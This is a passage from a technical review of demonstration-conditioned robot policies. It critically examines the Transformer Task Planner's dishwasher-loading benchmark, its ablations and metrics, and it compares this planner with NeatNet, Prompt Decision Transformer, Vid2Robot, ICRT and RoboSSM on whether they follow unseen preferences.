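| Cup | 4 | 0.729 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Glass | 3 | 0.268 | 4 | 0.867 |
| Small bowl | −1.5 | 0.003 | 2 | 0.117 |

The robot takes the cup in one case and the glass in the other. Only the contribution from cross-attention differs. If that contribution were zero, the scores would be 2, 3 and 0, and the robot would take the glass for both people.

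Once the cup is chosen, the scene tokens go through the decoder again together with the possible places for a cup. Suppose there are three places, and the new ACT output scores an occupied place in the top rack at 0.5, a free place beside it at 3, and a place in the bottom rack at −1. The free place gets a probability of 0.91, and the robot puts the cup there. The calculation then starts again with the cup in the rack, using new scene tokens and the same $\gamma$.

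The decoder gets no list of its earlier actions, so it must infer its progress from the scene. This usually works because the racks show what is already in them. But a closed rack hides its contents, so the current state may not reveal whether a dish loaded later will fit. Jain and colleagues tested whether a longer memory would help by giving the network up to seven earlier states. Networks with more history learned faster, but all of them reached about the same final accuracy, above 90% for the type of object to pick. The test used a single preference and covered only the choice of object, so it provides little evidence about whether memory helps when the policy must also follow a prompt.

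### Why the embedding has to keep time

Jain and colleagues build $\gamma$ from the whole demonstration because the final state doesn't show the order of loading. Two of the people described earlier end with identically loaded dishwashers, though one starts with the top rack and the other with the bottom. An encoder that used only the final state would produce the same embedding for both, and no decoder could recover from it which rack to open first.

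Locatello and colleagues prove that shuffling the input vectors does not change slot attention's output. This suits an image, whose regions have no natural order. In a demonstration the order matters, so the vectors must already contain information about time when they reach the slots.

The planner encodes the order of events in two ways. Each token includes a timestep, and masking in the transformer lets a token draw only on tokens before it in the sequence. A vector can therefore reflect earlier events in the prompt but not later ones. The ACT tokens mark where one state ends and the next begins.

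Removing the timestep from the tokens makes the loading order harder to infer, but even a shuffled collection of tokens would contain some clues to it. A cup loaded early appears on the counter in only a few states and in the rack in many, while a plate loaded last appears mostly on the counter. An encoder could use these proportions to infer which went in first, at least while the racks are open and their contents visible.

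### What the attribute ablation measures

An ablation removes part of a system to see how much performance depends on it. Jain and colleagues masked the pose, category and timestep in every combination and measured packing efficiency. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the number of correctly placed dishes in each rack matches an expert's.

| Pose | Category | Timestep | Packing efficiency |
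|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.606 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.517 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.419 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.411 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.142 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.027 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.000 |
| No | No | No | 0.000 |

Pose matters most. Removing it lowers the score from 0.606 to 0.142, while pose alone gives 0.411, about two thirds of the full score. The decoder's design largely explains why. The possible places for a cup differ only in pose, so without it their tokens are identical, and so are their dot products with the ACT output, whatever the prompt contained. Likewise, a cup on the counter and another already in the rack have identical tokens without pose. A policy that cannot distinguish between these places or cups will fail even if its embedding represents the user's preference perfectly.

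Removing the category lowers the score to 0.419. The drop is smaller than one might expect in a task about sorting dishes by type, perhaps because other inputs also indicate the type. For instance, a dish's pose includes its height above the counter, and the places available in the second pass depend on what the robot has picked up.

The timestep adds 0.089 when pose and category are both present but only 0.008 when the category is missing. This fits the idea that "early" and "late" are useful only if the network can also identify what was early or late. The paper gives one number per combination and doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so a difference of 0.008 may be only noise.

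The drop in packing efficiency from 0.606 to 0.517 when the timestep is removed is a poor measure of how much knowing the demonstrator's order helps. Packing efficiency hardly measures order, and Jain and colleagues note that a policy can load the racks in the wrong order and still get a perfect packing score. They measure the sequence of actions separately, but the ablation table doesn't include that measure. The transformer's masking also supplies some information about order even without the timestep.

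Tokens in the current scene also carry the timestep, so it works as a step counter for the robot's own run, independent of the prompt. Because the number of dishes per rack barely varied in training, some of the lost 0.089 could come from removing this counter.

The prompt and the scene share one instance encoder, and Jain and colleagues describe the masking as removing information from the instance tokens in general. For any of the three attributes, a lower score can therefore mean that the encoder failed to infer the preference, that the decoder had too little information about the scene, or both. The ablation is good evidence that the policy as a whole uses all three attributes, but it doesn't show which of them the embedding contains or whether $\gamma$ represents an order of dishes at all.

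Masking attributes only in the prompt would separate these explanations, because the decoder would still receive the full scene. Another test would keep the scene fixed and replace the prompt with one from a person who loads in the opposite order, as in the three-object example. If the planner's first choice changed to match, the embedding must contain some information about order and the decoder must be using it.

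## How well did the Transformer Task Planner follow unseen preferences?

In simulated dishwasher loading, the Transformer Task Planner scored 0.54 out of 1 when the prompt showed a preference absent from training, and 0.62 when it showed one seen in training. Jain and colleagues take this as evidence that the planner generalises to unseen preferences. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on what the score measures and on how well a policy could do without inferring anything new from the prompt.

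### The benchmark

The tests take place in an artist's interactive model of one apartment kitchen, where a script provides the expert demonstrations. Each preference specifies which rack to load first, which types of dish belong in each rack, and the order in which to load them. Jain and colleagues generated 100 sessions for each of 12 preferences, using seven preferences for training and holding out the other five. They also built an interface for people to record demonstrations by clicking on dishes and places, but all the sessions in the dataset are scripted.

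The count of $2 \times 7! = 10{,}080$ possible preferences matches what you would get if every preference put three of the seven dish types on the top rack and four on the bottom. There are $7!$ ways to order the types, with the first three going on the top rack and the rest on the bottom, and two choices of which rack to load first. All three example preferences in the paper have this three-four split. If the split could vary, there would be more possible preferences.

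In each test, the planner receives one session as its prompt, then acts from a new starting scene until the run ends. The script loads the dishwasher from the same start, and the score compares the two runs. The planner is not given the script's run. As in training, more dishes appear on the counter partway through.

Such a rollout is harder than predicting the expert's next action in a recorded state, because one mistake can block later steps. For example, a robot that fails to pull out a rack can't load anything into it, however good its later predictions are. Jain reports in the thesis that the planner almost always chose the right type of object on states sampled from the training data.

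The tests on trained preferences use ten held-out sessions per preference. Other tests use the five held-out preferences, or allow 3 to 5 or 8 to 10 objects per rack instead of the 6 or 7 in training.

### What the two scores count

Packing efficiency compares the contents of the racks. If the expert put $n$ dishes in a rack, and the policy put $m$ dishes there in line with the preference, the score for that rack is

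$$r = \frac{m}{\max(m, n)}.$$

In the 2022 paper, Jain and colleagues give a formula that adds up these scores for both racks and all sessions. They state that the result lies between 0 and 1, but the formula would give 2 for one perfect session and 20 for ten. The sum needs to be divided by twice the number of sessions. In the thesis, Jain renames the measure Spatial Preference Adherence and averages over the racks. The scores are the same in both documents, so the mistake seems to be only in the printed formula.

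The second measure, inverse edit distance, compares the order of actions:

$$ED = 1 - \frac{L(\hat\tau, \tau)}{|\tau|},$$

where $\tau$ is the expert's sequence, $\hat\tau$ is the policy's, and $L$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other.

For example, a user might load a cup and then a glass in the top rack, followed by a big plate and then a big bowl in the bottom rack. If T and B stand for moving the top and bottom racks in or out, and c, g, p and b stand for loading the cup, glass, plate and bowl, the expert's run is T c g T B p b B, which has eight actions.

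| What the policy does | Sequence | Packing efficiency | Inverse edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert's order | T c g T B p b B | 1 | 1 |
| Loads the bottom rack first | B p b B T c g T | 1 | 0 |
| Swaps the glass and the bowl | T c b T B p g B | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Stops after the top rack | T c g T | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loads correctly, then moves a rack ten more times | T c g T B p b B, then ten more moves | 1 | −0.25 |

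In the second row, packing efficiency is perfect even though the policy did the whole job in the wrong order. The last row shows a flaw in the order score, which can fall below zero when the policy takes many more steps than the expert. Jain's later version, Temporal Preference Adherence, divides by the length of the longer sequence and would give 0.44 for that run. It also compares only what the robot picked up, whereas the 2022 version includes where each dish went, so scores from the two versions can't be compared directly.

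A third measure, temporal efficiency, multiplies packing efficiency by the ratio of the expert's steps to the policy's. Jain and colleagues introduced it to penalise policies that keep opening and closing racks. It would also be 0.44 in the last row.

The paper and the thesis plot the order scores but don't give their values in the text, so all the numbers below are scores for packing efficiency. The 10,080 preferences include only 35 ways to choose which three types go in the top rack, and each split covers 288 preferences that differ only in order. A policy that confused two preferences with the same split could still get a perfect packing score.

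### Results on trained and unseen preferences

| Test | Transformer Task Planner | Graph network with the true preference label |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Unseen preferences | 0.54 | No drop |
| Unseen numbers of objects | 0.34 | Close to the planner |

Moving to unseen preferences costs the planner 0.08, or 13% of its score. Moving to unseen numbers of objects costs it 0.28, or 45%.

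The planner's score is low even on the preferences it was trained on. At 0.62, it leaves more than a third of the expert's work undone or done in the wrong rack. The text gives no margin of error for 0.62 or 0.54, and with only five held-out preferences, one result can change the average a lot. If one of the five had scored 0.3 lower, the average would have fallen from 0.54 to 0.48.

The graph network combines two earlier methods. It treats each visible object as a node in a graph and, like the planner, chooses what to pick up and where to put it. It receives a 12-number code, with a 1 in the position of the correct preference, instead of a prompt. Jain and colleagues stress that this code is privileged information, because the planner has to infer the preference from a demonstration.

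The comparison doesn't measure preference inference alone. A network that is given the correct preference and still scores 0.34 must be failing at something else, such as finding a free place or completing a long sequence. The graph network also receives each object's position and size as raw numbers, while the planner first expands them into much longer vectors. Jain notes in the thesis that a graph network with attention over all pairs of objects, plus a time feature, would in theory be equivalent to the transformer. The gap of 0.28 may therefore come largely from implementation details.

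According to Jain, the researchers also trained the graph network on all 12 preferences, including the five that the planner had not seen, which explains why its score doesn't drop. A planner that received the same labels would have been a better comparison, since it would show how much the planner loses by having to infer the preference.

The thesis adds a fairer baseline that infers the preference from the prompt. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a small set of random variables, encodes the prompt and passes the result to the same kind of graph network. Jain reports that the planner beat this baseline on both trained and unseen preferences. The graph network given true labels packed better than the one that inferred the preference, but the two were similar on order. The comparison favours the planner as a complete system, but it doesn't isolate the effect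 of the prompt encoder, because the rest of the policy also differs.

Two other baselines hardly loaded the dishwasher. One was a graph network trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each dish it picked in the preferred order and put in the preferred rack. It scored 0.017 after 32,000 interactions with the simulator. The other was a policy that chose at random among the visible objects and places.

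### Where the runs went wrong

Jain counted the planner's errors over 63 rollouts. The planner never broke a physical rule of the task, such as by putting a dish in a closed rack or an occupied place. Most of its errors were placing dishes in the wrong rack or in the wrong order. It also repeated actions that achieved nothing, such as picking up a dish it had already put away, which ended most rollouts. Many rollouts had few or no preference errors, but a smaller number had many.

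The planner's design may encourage these loops. The decoder has no record of its earlier actions, so after an action that leaves the scene unchanged, only the step number in its input is different. A robot stuck in a loop loses packing points for every dish still on the counter, even if it inferred the preference correctly.

The 63 rollouts seem to be nine for each of seven preferences. The model was trained on seven preferences, so the analysis probably describes the score of 0.62 and not the drop to 0.54. It shows that wrong racks and wrong orders are common even with familiar preferences.

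The failures with unusual numbers of objects have other causes. The planner did well with 5 to 7 objects per rack and worse as the number moved away from that range. With 3 or 4 objects, it closed the dishwasher too early, which Jain and colleagues attribute to its never having encountered such states in training. Counting steps alone doesn't explain this, because it should have made the planner keep the racks open too long. With 8 to 10 objects, there are more possible actions at each step, and the planner is more likely to pick a type of dish that doesn't fit the preference. Jain describes the decline as steeper above the 5-to-7 range than below it.

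Scores for different numbers of objects are also hard to compare directly. One missing dish lowers the packing score by 0.17 when each rack should hold three dishes, but by 0.05 when each should hold ten. The decline with many objects is therefore more serious than an equal decline with few.

Jain and colleagues suggest using richer training data and hiding some objects at random during training. Either might help the planner handle different numbers of objects, but neither would add new preferences to the training data.

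### The trial on a real robot

For the hardware test, Jain and colleagues replaced the dishwasher with a two-drawer cabinet and used a Franka Panda arm, a common research robot. A person recorded one demonstration, which the researchers cut by hand into pick-and-place steps. They gave the robot this demonstration as a prompt in two variations of a scene with two bowls, a cup and a plate. They report success rates of 100% in one scene and 75% in the other, or seven of eight objects overall.

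Those percentages cover only the choice of what to pick up and when. Jain explains that the hardware test did not involve reasoning about placement, because the robot dropped each dish at a fixed position in the drawer. Hand-written routines opened and closed the drawers. The researchers also put the plate on a stand because the cameras had trouble finding its edge when it lay flat on the table.

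The 2022 paper attributes the failure to the perception system classifying a bowl as a plate, but according to the main text of the thesis, the system classified the bowl as a cup. Jain and colleagues show four runs on the project page. The robot put away all four objects in two of them and missed a toppled dish in the others, once the plate mentioned earlier and once a bowl. These are all perception errors, so the planner may have chosen sensibly given the list of objects it received. When a grasp failed, it measured the scene again and retried.

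The trial shows that a planner trained in simulation can work with camera data and a human demonstration, at least in a very small scene. It is weak evidence about how well the planner follows preferences, because the researchers used only one prompt and do not say whether the demonstrated preference was one of the seven from training. A second prompt with the opposite drawer order, in the same two scenes, would have shown whether the demonstration controlled the robot's choices.

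### How much could a policy score without following the new preference?

A policy can get a moderate packing score while ignoring the user's preference. If a competent robot tossed a coin to choose a rack for each dish, about half of the dishes would end up in the right rack, for a score of around 0.5. Jain gives the chance of a perfect score under random rack choice as $(1/2)^N$ for $N$ objects, but scores like 0.54 are better compared with the average of 0.5. The random baseline scored far below 0.5 because it also chose objects and places at random and had to complete a sequence of 20 to 30 steps.

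The score for following the wrong preference can be even higher. Jain and colleagues write that a policy with the wrong preference scores 0. With three types on top and four below, this can't happen if the robot puts everything away and the scene contains every type, because any two preferences agree on the rack for at least one type of dish. In the thesis, Jain says only that the score is low. Even that isn't always so. Of the three example preferences, the first and second differ only in which rack comes first, so following one in place of the other gives a perfect 1.0. The first and third disagree on small plates and small bowls but agree on the other five types. With equal numbers of each type, confusing them gives

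$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac23 + \tfrac34\right) \approx 0.71.$$

If all the preferences were a random sample from the 10,080, any pair would share all three top-rack types with probability 1/35 (a packing score of 1), two with probability 12/35 (0.71), one with probability 18/35 (0.42) and none with probability 4/35 (0.13). The average score would be 0.5. For a new user, the best match among seven trained preferences would average about 0.75.

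The planner doesn't perfectly execute even the preferences it was trained on, so the last column of the table shows each score multiplied by 0.62. This assumes that the planner would carry out the wrong preference as well as one it was trained on.

| Policy | Score with perfect execution | Score at the planner's level of execution |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the same trained preference | 0.50 | 0.31 |
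| Follows the trained preference nearest to the prompt | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Follows the new preference | 1.00 | 0.62 |

The measured 0.54 falls between the last two rows. On these assumptions, it is well above what the planner would score by ignoring the prompt, and somewhat above what it would score by recognising and following the nearest trained preference. This is mild evidence of real generalisation, but it depends on which preferences were held out, and Jain and colleagues may not have drawn those at random. If three of the five held-out preferences had the same split as a trained one, and the other two were as close as the first and third examples, the nearest-preference policy would score 0.55.

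The high accuracy on recorded states also doesn't show whether the network uses the prompt. With only seven trained preferences, the first rack and the first few dishes may be enough to identify which preference the expert is following. If those early choices left two of 30 decisions undetermined and the network guessed half of those correctly, it would be right 97% of the time without using the prompt.

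Three controls would give a more direct answer:

- Removing the prompt would show how much of the score comes from the scene and from habits learned in training.
- Swapping the prompt in a fixed scene would show whether the robot's actions change to match.
- Replacing the prompt with one from the nearest trained preference would show whether the planner gains anything from seeing the new one. If the score stayed at 0.54, the planner would only be recognising familiar habits.

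Neither the July 2022 version of the paper nor the thesis's account of the planner reports any of these. They would need no new training, since the weights stay fixed and the sessions already exist. Scoring them by order as well as by packing would also separate preferences that share a split.

Even with good controls, the held-out preferences would be a narrow sample of what people want. Like the training preferences, they come from one script and vary in which rack is loaded first, what goes in each rack and the order of the types. The script is also perfectly consistent. The benchmark has nothing like a person who alternates between racks, keeps a corner free for a large pan, or changes habits when in a hurry.

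### Four training preferences did about as well as seven

Jain and colleagues also trained the planner on different numbers of preferences and tested each version on unseen ones. Training on more than four preferences brought only minor gains, and they conclude that four to seven are enough for the kinds of preference in their benchmark. However, adding more sessions per preference continued to improve performance in new scenes with the same preference.

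The paper's conclusion may be right for this benchmark, since a planner that has learned the general rule "load the types in the order shown" might need few examples of it. But a planner that only found the nearest trained preference would show almost the same plateau. By the calculation above, its expected score would rise only from 0.43 with four training preferences to 0.47 with seven.

The planner scores 0.54 on unseen preferences and 0.62 on trained ones, so if its other mistakes stay the same, even perfect inference of new preferences might add only about 0.08. The experiment also covers very few of the 10,080 preferences (four are 0.04% and seven are 0.07%), so the plateau doesn't show what would happen with 70 or 700.

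## What other ways are there to condition a policy on a demonstration, and do they transfer?

The Transformer Task Planner reduces a demonstration to 50 vectors before its decoder chooses an action. Some other systems give the policy much less, in one case a single short vector, while others give it every image in the recording. A policy can't follow a preference that its input leaves out, however much it is trained.

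### One vector for each person

*My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) describes NeatNet, a system that predicts where a particular person would put things, given one or more scenes that the person has already tidied. Each scene becomes a graph with one node per object, containing the object's position and a description of what it is. For household objects, the description comes from a word embedding, a vector close to those of words used in similar contexts. A laptop therefore gets a description similar to a computer's, even if no training scene contained a laptop.

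Graph attention layers, which work much like the self-attention in the planner, update each node with a weighted average over the whole scene. The network then adds up the nodes and uses the result to compute a mean and a variance for the person's preference vector $u$. A second graph network receives $u$ and a list of objects, and predicts a position for each one. Together the two networks form a variational autoencoder, which learns to rebuild the scene by minimising

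$$L = \|\hat p - p\|^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(u \mid s, p)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big),$$

where $p$ is the true positions, $\hat p$ the predicted ones, $s$ the object descriptions and $q$ the distribution that the encoder computes for $u$. The second term keeps this distribution close to a standard normal one, so that people's vectors don't scatter too widely. Because $u$ is small, the encoder does best by keeping features that affect many objects at once, such as whether the person is left-handed. If someone has tidied several scenes, NeatNet averages the vectors.

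The data came from 75 people, who each spent about five minutes arranging objects in a web simulator. The scenes were a dining table, an office desk and two abstract scenes in which people had to sort shapes into two lines by colour or by shape. Kapelyukh and Johns trained NeatNet on 67 people and held out the other eight. In most tests, these eight rated the tidiness of arrangements from 0 to 10 by their own standards.

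| Test | NeatNet | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a scene the person had tidied | 8.76 | 8.51 for an exact copy of the person's own arrangement |
| The same, with $u$ set to zero | 3.63 | |
| Place an object absent from training | 8.63 | 6.01 for a weighted average of the positions of similar objects |
| Arrange one abstract scene after seeing the other | 9.65 | 5.88 for copying a random training user |
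| Put back a missing object on the dining table | 2.58 cm off | 10.40 cm off for the average position in training |

Setting $u$ to zero is the kind of no-prompt control that the planner's experiments lack. The large drop shows that NeatNet's arrangements depend on what it inferred about the person. The drop may overstate that dependence, though, because a zero vector can produce an average arrangement that suits nobody. With $u$ set to zero, the fork ended up 15 cm from where the person had put it, as might happen if the network placed the fork between the positions that left-handed and right-handed people use.

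The abstract scenes give the best evidence of transfer, because NeatNet inferred a preference in one scene and applied it in another. But the preference was mostly a choice between two options. When Kapelyukh and Johns plotted the users' vectors, people who sorted by colour formed one cluster and people who sorted by shape formed another. The dining-table vectors also separated by handedness. So although the eight test users were new, NeatNet could probably do well by matching each of them to a familiar group.

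NeatNet also has no access to the order of actions. It outputs only a target arrangement, so a separate planner has to decide how to reach it.

### A few steps of a recording

Each step that the model in *Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization* receives, whether from the prompt or from its own recent history, has three parts: the state $s$, the action $a$, and the return-to-go $\hat r$, which is the total reward still to come. At test time, the input is

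$$\hat r^*_1, s^*_1, a^*_1, \ldots, \hat r^*_{K^*}, s^*_{K^*}, a^*_{K^*},\;\; \hat r_{t-K+1}, s_{t-K+1}, a_{t-K+1}, \ldots, \hat r_t, s_t,$$

and the network predicts the action $a_t$. Starred items come from the demonstration. The history has $K = 20$ steps, while the prompt has between 2 and 15 in the main experiments. For the policy's own run, the researchers set a target return at the start and subtract each reward as it arrives. This requires a reward function, which a recording of somebody loading a dishwasher doesn't include.

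The prompted model did much better than a version without a prompt in all five simulated environments tested. Four of them had held-out tasks: new running speeds for a simulated cheetah, new directions for a four-legged "ant", new numbers for a robot arm to reach on a number pad, and new target positions for another arm. In the fifth, the cheetah had to run forward or backward, but both tasks were also in the training set.

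These are all differences in the goal, because the reward depends on the target speed, direction or position. The cheetah and the ant are the most relevant here, because a speed could count as a preference if the goal were only to run. However, the training tasks covered their ranges densely. With 35 training speeds spread at random between 0 and 3, the nearest to a new speed is about 0.04 away on average. With 45 directions spread around a circle, the nearest is about 4 degrees off, and an ant running 4 degrees off course loses just 0.2% of its speed in the right direction. Copying the nearest training task would therefore score almost as well as inferring the new one.

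A harder test used eight training directions and three test directions outside their range. The prompted model still beat the versions without a prompt, but its results varied widely. It also failed to generalise on ML10, a benchmark of more varied manipulation tasks, even with prompts from expert runs.

Prompt length made little difference. When the prompt grew from two steps to 40, the return went from 926 to 927 in the forward-or-backward task and from 410 to 324 for the ant. The longer prompt helped only with the cheetah's speed, where the penalty shrank from 45 to 34. The researchers conclude that the sequence of events in the prompt wasn't crucial in these environments, though they expect it to matter in tasks such as using several tools in order. These results are therefore poor evidence about preferences that exist only in the sequence, such as rack order.

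The researchers also varied the quality of the prompt in the cheetah task with different target speeds, taking demonstrations from early, middle and late in the training of the agent that produced the data. A model trained on expert data did well with expert or medium prompts and badly with random ones. A model trained on random data did equally badly whatever the prompt. The researchers interpret the first result as the model matching the demonstrator's skill, which would be a way of following how a task was done. But a random run also gives little information about the target speed, so the model may have done badly because the prompt didn't show how fast to go.

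### A video of a person

The easiest way to record a person demonstrating a task is on video, which contains no robot actions or rewards. Vid2Robot (2024) uses 16 frames from such a video as its prompt, including the first and last. An image network turns these frames into 3,136 vectors, and a small set of learned queries condenses them into 64, which serves much the same purpose as slot attention. The eight most recent frames from the robot's own camera go through the same process. Cross-attention lets the robot's 64 vectors draw on the prompt's 64, and a decoder turns the result into arm movements.

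Jain and colleagues compared Vid2Robot with BC-Z, an earlier video-conditioned policy, after training both on the same data. They ran each policy 72 times per type of prompt on nine tasks. With human videos, Vid2Robot succeeded in 52.8% of runs and BC-Z in 30.6%. With robot videos, the figures were 54.9% and 52.6%, so most of Vid2Robot's advantage comes from bridging the difference between a human hand and a robot gripper. In a larger comparison on two tasks, Vid2Robot led 43.4% to 30.2% overall and by about 7 points on each task.

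All nine tasks used to test Vid2Robot were in its training set. The prompt videos were new, and the objects, lighting and backgrounds varied, but the evaluation didn't test unseen tasks or unseen preferences. It does show that the video matters, since Vid2Robot succeeded in only 23% of runs on three tasks when the prompt was blank frames.

The transfer test went further by removing the demonstrated object from the scene. For example, the video showed a person standing a Coke can upright, and the robot had a soft toy or a banana in front of it. Over five videos and six objects, Vid2Robot carried out the demonstrated motion in 34.2% of runs, against 17.5% for BC-Z. Its success varied a lot between motions:

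- placing an object into a drawer: 54.2%, against 29.2% for BC-Z
- picking up: 45.8% for both
- knocking over: 29.2%, against 0%
- picking an object out of a drawer and placing it on the counter: 25.0%, against 0%
- standing an object upright: 16.7%, against 12.5%

This is evidence that part of the embedding represents a motion separately from its object. But the motions had appeared in training, and each was the task itself rather than a particular person's way of doing it.

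Vid2Robot trains on videos paired by instruction, which doesn't reward copying how a person does the task, and its three additional losses probably discourage such copying further. One aligns frames at the same stage of a task, another brings together the embeddings of two videos of the same task even if it is done differently in each, and the third matches each video to its written instruction. Together, the losses raised success on the nine tasks from 45% to 61%.

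Sixteen frames are also few for a long job. They are enough for the 5-to-20-second videos in the experiments, but a 30-step dishwasher session would have about two steps per frame. Jain and colleagues handle longer jobs by giving the robot several videos in sequence, for example of opening a drawer, putting something in and closing it. The person who arranges the videos supplies the order, so the policy doesn't have to infer it.

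### The whole recording as the prompt

*In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents ICRT, the In-Context Robot Transformer. Its network treats the demonstration and the current run as one sequence and continues it, as a language model continues a text. There is no separate encoder that compresses the demonstration. Each moment adds one token for the camera images and the arm's position and another for the action. The network can attend to every earlier moment in its window, including all of the demonstration, so the policy has access to the demonstration's order, speed and path.

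Fu and colleagues collected training scenes in which the robot could do more than two tasks, so that it needed the prompt to determine which one to do. They then tested it on 12 new tasks, six that involved picking up and placing an object and six that involved poking one. They define a new task as a familiar type of motion with an unseen object, although half of the test tasks used objects from the training data in new combinations. For each task, a person recorded three demonstrations by remote control. The robot received one of them at random and was tested in a scene that differed from all three.

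| Policy | Pick and place | Poke | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRT | 65.0% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| Policy given an image of the goal | 33.3% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| ICRT trained with a loss on the prompt too | 21.7% | 23.3% | 22.5% |

After a poke, the scene looks almost the same as before, so a picture of the goal hardly helps, whereas a recording shows the poke itself. An encoder that uses only finished arrangements, like NeatNet's, would have the same problem. The poking result still concerns a difference between tasks, since poking a toy and picking it up are different goals.

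In the last row, the network was also trained to predict the actions inside the prompt. Fu and colleagues suggest that this teaches it to stop relying on the prompt, because it has to predict those actions without a demonstration in scenes that allow several tasks. The Prompt Decision Transformer was also trained this way and still benefited from its prompts, so the harm may depend on the data and the design.

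Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ICLR*, later retested ICRT and got worse results. Trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, it averaged 16.3% success on 18 unseen tasks, reaching 44% on one group of tasks but less than 1% in the kitchen and study scenes. On a real robot, with their own objects and 825 training demonstrations, it scored 48.3% for poking and 22.5% for picking and placing. The training data differ from Fu and colleagues', so the results don't contradict each other, but ICRT clearly doesn't achieve 79.2% in general.

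Nguyen and colleagues' own system adds five points to each moment of the prompt, marking where the gripper will go in the camera image. The network learns to predict these points before the action. Its best version averaged 54.1% success on the simulated tasks, and on the real robot it reached 71.7% for poking and 60.0% for picking and placing. The predicted points help explain why a run failed. In 20 failed attempts to put a tomato in a bowl, 40% had points leading to the wrong object or container, and for poking a toy hippo the share was 45%. In the remaining failures, the points were right but the robot missed or dropped the object. A success rate on unseen tasks therefore combines errors in reading the demonstration with errors in movement, as the planner's packing score does. *A Hierarchical Spatiotemporal Action Tokenizer for In-Context Imitation Learning in Robotics* (2026) refines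 the same approach by changing how actions become tokens.

### Long prompts

Keeping the whole recording limits how long a demonstration can be. ICRT's window covers 512 moments, or about 34 seconds at the speed of Fu and colleagues' robot, and it has to hold the current run too. If each of the 30 steps in a dishwasher session took ten seconds, the demonstration alone would last five minutes and fill about nine windows. Demonstrations that show a preferred order for a long job are therefore the most likely to be cut off.

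Yoo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboSSM*, replace attention with a state-space model, which reads the sequence once and keeps a running memory of fixed size. Attention compares each moment of the prompt with all the earlier ones, so the cost of processing the prompt grows with the square of its length. For a state-space model, the cost grows in proportion to the length. Their model, Longhorn, updates its memory $s_t$ by solving

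$$s_t = \arg\min_{s}\; \|s - s_{t-1}\|^2 + \|s\,k_t - x_t\|^2_{\beta_t},$$

where $x_t$ is the new observation, $k_t$ is a key computed from it, and $\beta_t$ sets how much weight the new observation gets. The first term preserves what is already in the memory, and the second stores the observation so that the key can retrieve it. In RoboSSM, the memory in each block of the network has $512 \times 16 = 8{,}192$ numbers, however long the prompt is. It is a bottleneck again, like the planner's slots, and later events can overwrite earlier ones. Yoo and colleagues found that scaling $\beta_t$ at test time, which can help the memory retain the prompt, affected success, but the best setting differed between groups of tasks.

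The RoboSSM paper trained RoboSSM and its own version of ICRT with two demonstrations in the prompt, then tested both with up to 32. ICRT's success fell sharply as soon as the prompt had more than two. RoboSSM kept working, and on the LIBERO-Object tasks it did best with 32. It also performed better than ICRT when each frame of the demonstration was repeated up to 16 times, as if the demonstrator had moved very slowly.

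The difference was smaller when training and test prompts both had four demonstrations. ICRT scored higher on LIBERO-Object (66.3% against 57.9%), while RoboSSM scored higher in the study scenes (34.2% against 22.5%) and the living room (33.8% against 23.3%). Both did very badly in the kitchen, where RoboSSM scored 3.8% and ICRT 0%. Each of these groups had only two held-out tasks, and all the tests were in simulation.

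More demonstrations don't always help, even when the policy can process them. Nguyen and colleagues found no clear gain from giving any of the models they tested two or three demonstrations instead of one. But their task was putting a tomato in a bowl, which one demonstration shows completely. Several demonstrations could be more useful for a preference that a single one shows only in part.

### Were the held-out cases preferences or tasks?

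| System | What the policy receives | What is lost | What was new at test time | Preference or task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeatNet | One vector per person | Order, speed and path | Eight people | Preference, but probably of a familiar kind |
| Prompt Decision Transformer | Usually 2 to 15 steps | Most of a long job | Speeds, directions and targets | Task |
| Vid2Robot | 64 vectors from 16 frames | Events between the frames | Videos of trained tasks, and other objects for trained motions | Neither in the main test; task in the transfer test |
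| ICRT | Every moment in its window | Anything beyond the window | Objects and combinations for trained motions | Task |
| RoboSSM | A memory of fixed size | The recorded actions, and whatever the memory overwrites | Two tasks per group | Task |

A small change to one RoboSSM experiment would have tested whether the policy follows a demonstrated preference. Yoo and colleagues trained policies only on shorter tasks, then tested them on two longer ones of the form "put both objects in the container". RoboSSM scored 16.1% with two demonstrations and 17.4% with four, while ICRT scored zero. Each correctly placed object earned half a point, whichever went in first. Prompting the robot with demonstrations of each order and recording which object it moved first would have shown whether it followed the demonstrator, although with so few successes the answer might have been unclear.

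Liang and colleagues' LIBERO-Order tasks measure this, but their policy was trained on both orders. The test introduced new objects but no new kind of preference.

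## Why could a policy follow a preference it never saw, and how much variety does that take?

Liang and colleagues' policy recognised an order it had been trained on, but that isn't enough when nobody in the training data shares the user's preference. A short calculation shows that a policy that minimises its training loss perfectly can then fail, however clear the prompt is. Real networks don't always minimise their loss perfectly, and with enough variety in training, this can help them follow a preference they never saw.

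### The best policy for the training data

In training, the prompt $\tau$ and the pair of state $S$ and action $a$ come from separate draws among the recordings of one preference $m$. (This ignores the few pairs of a recording with itself.) The policy receives $\tau$ and $S$ but not $m$. Its loss is lowest when the probability it gives each action matches how often that action goes with that prompt and scene in the training data:

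$$\pi^*(a \mid S, \tau) = \sum_m p(m \mid \tau, S)\, \pi_m(a \mid S).$$

Here $\pi_m(a \mid S)$ is how people with preference $m$ act in that scene, and $p(m \mid \tau, S)$ is the probability that the prompt and the scene came from someone with preference $m$. Before anyone has moved a dish, the scene contains no information about the person, so this weight is $p(m \mid \tau)$. The formula is the same mixture as for pooled demonstrations, with the prompt as extra evidence.

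The sum includes only trained preferences, and a prompt can change only their weights. Because the weights add up to one, the policy can never give an action a higher probability than the action has under the trained preference that favours it most.

### An example with three types of dish

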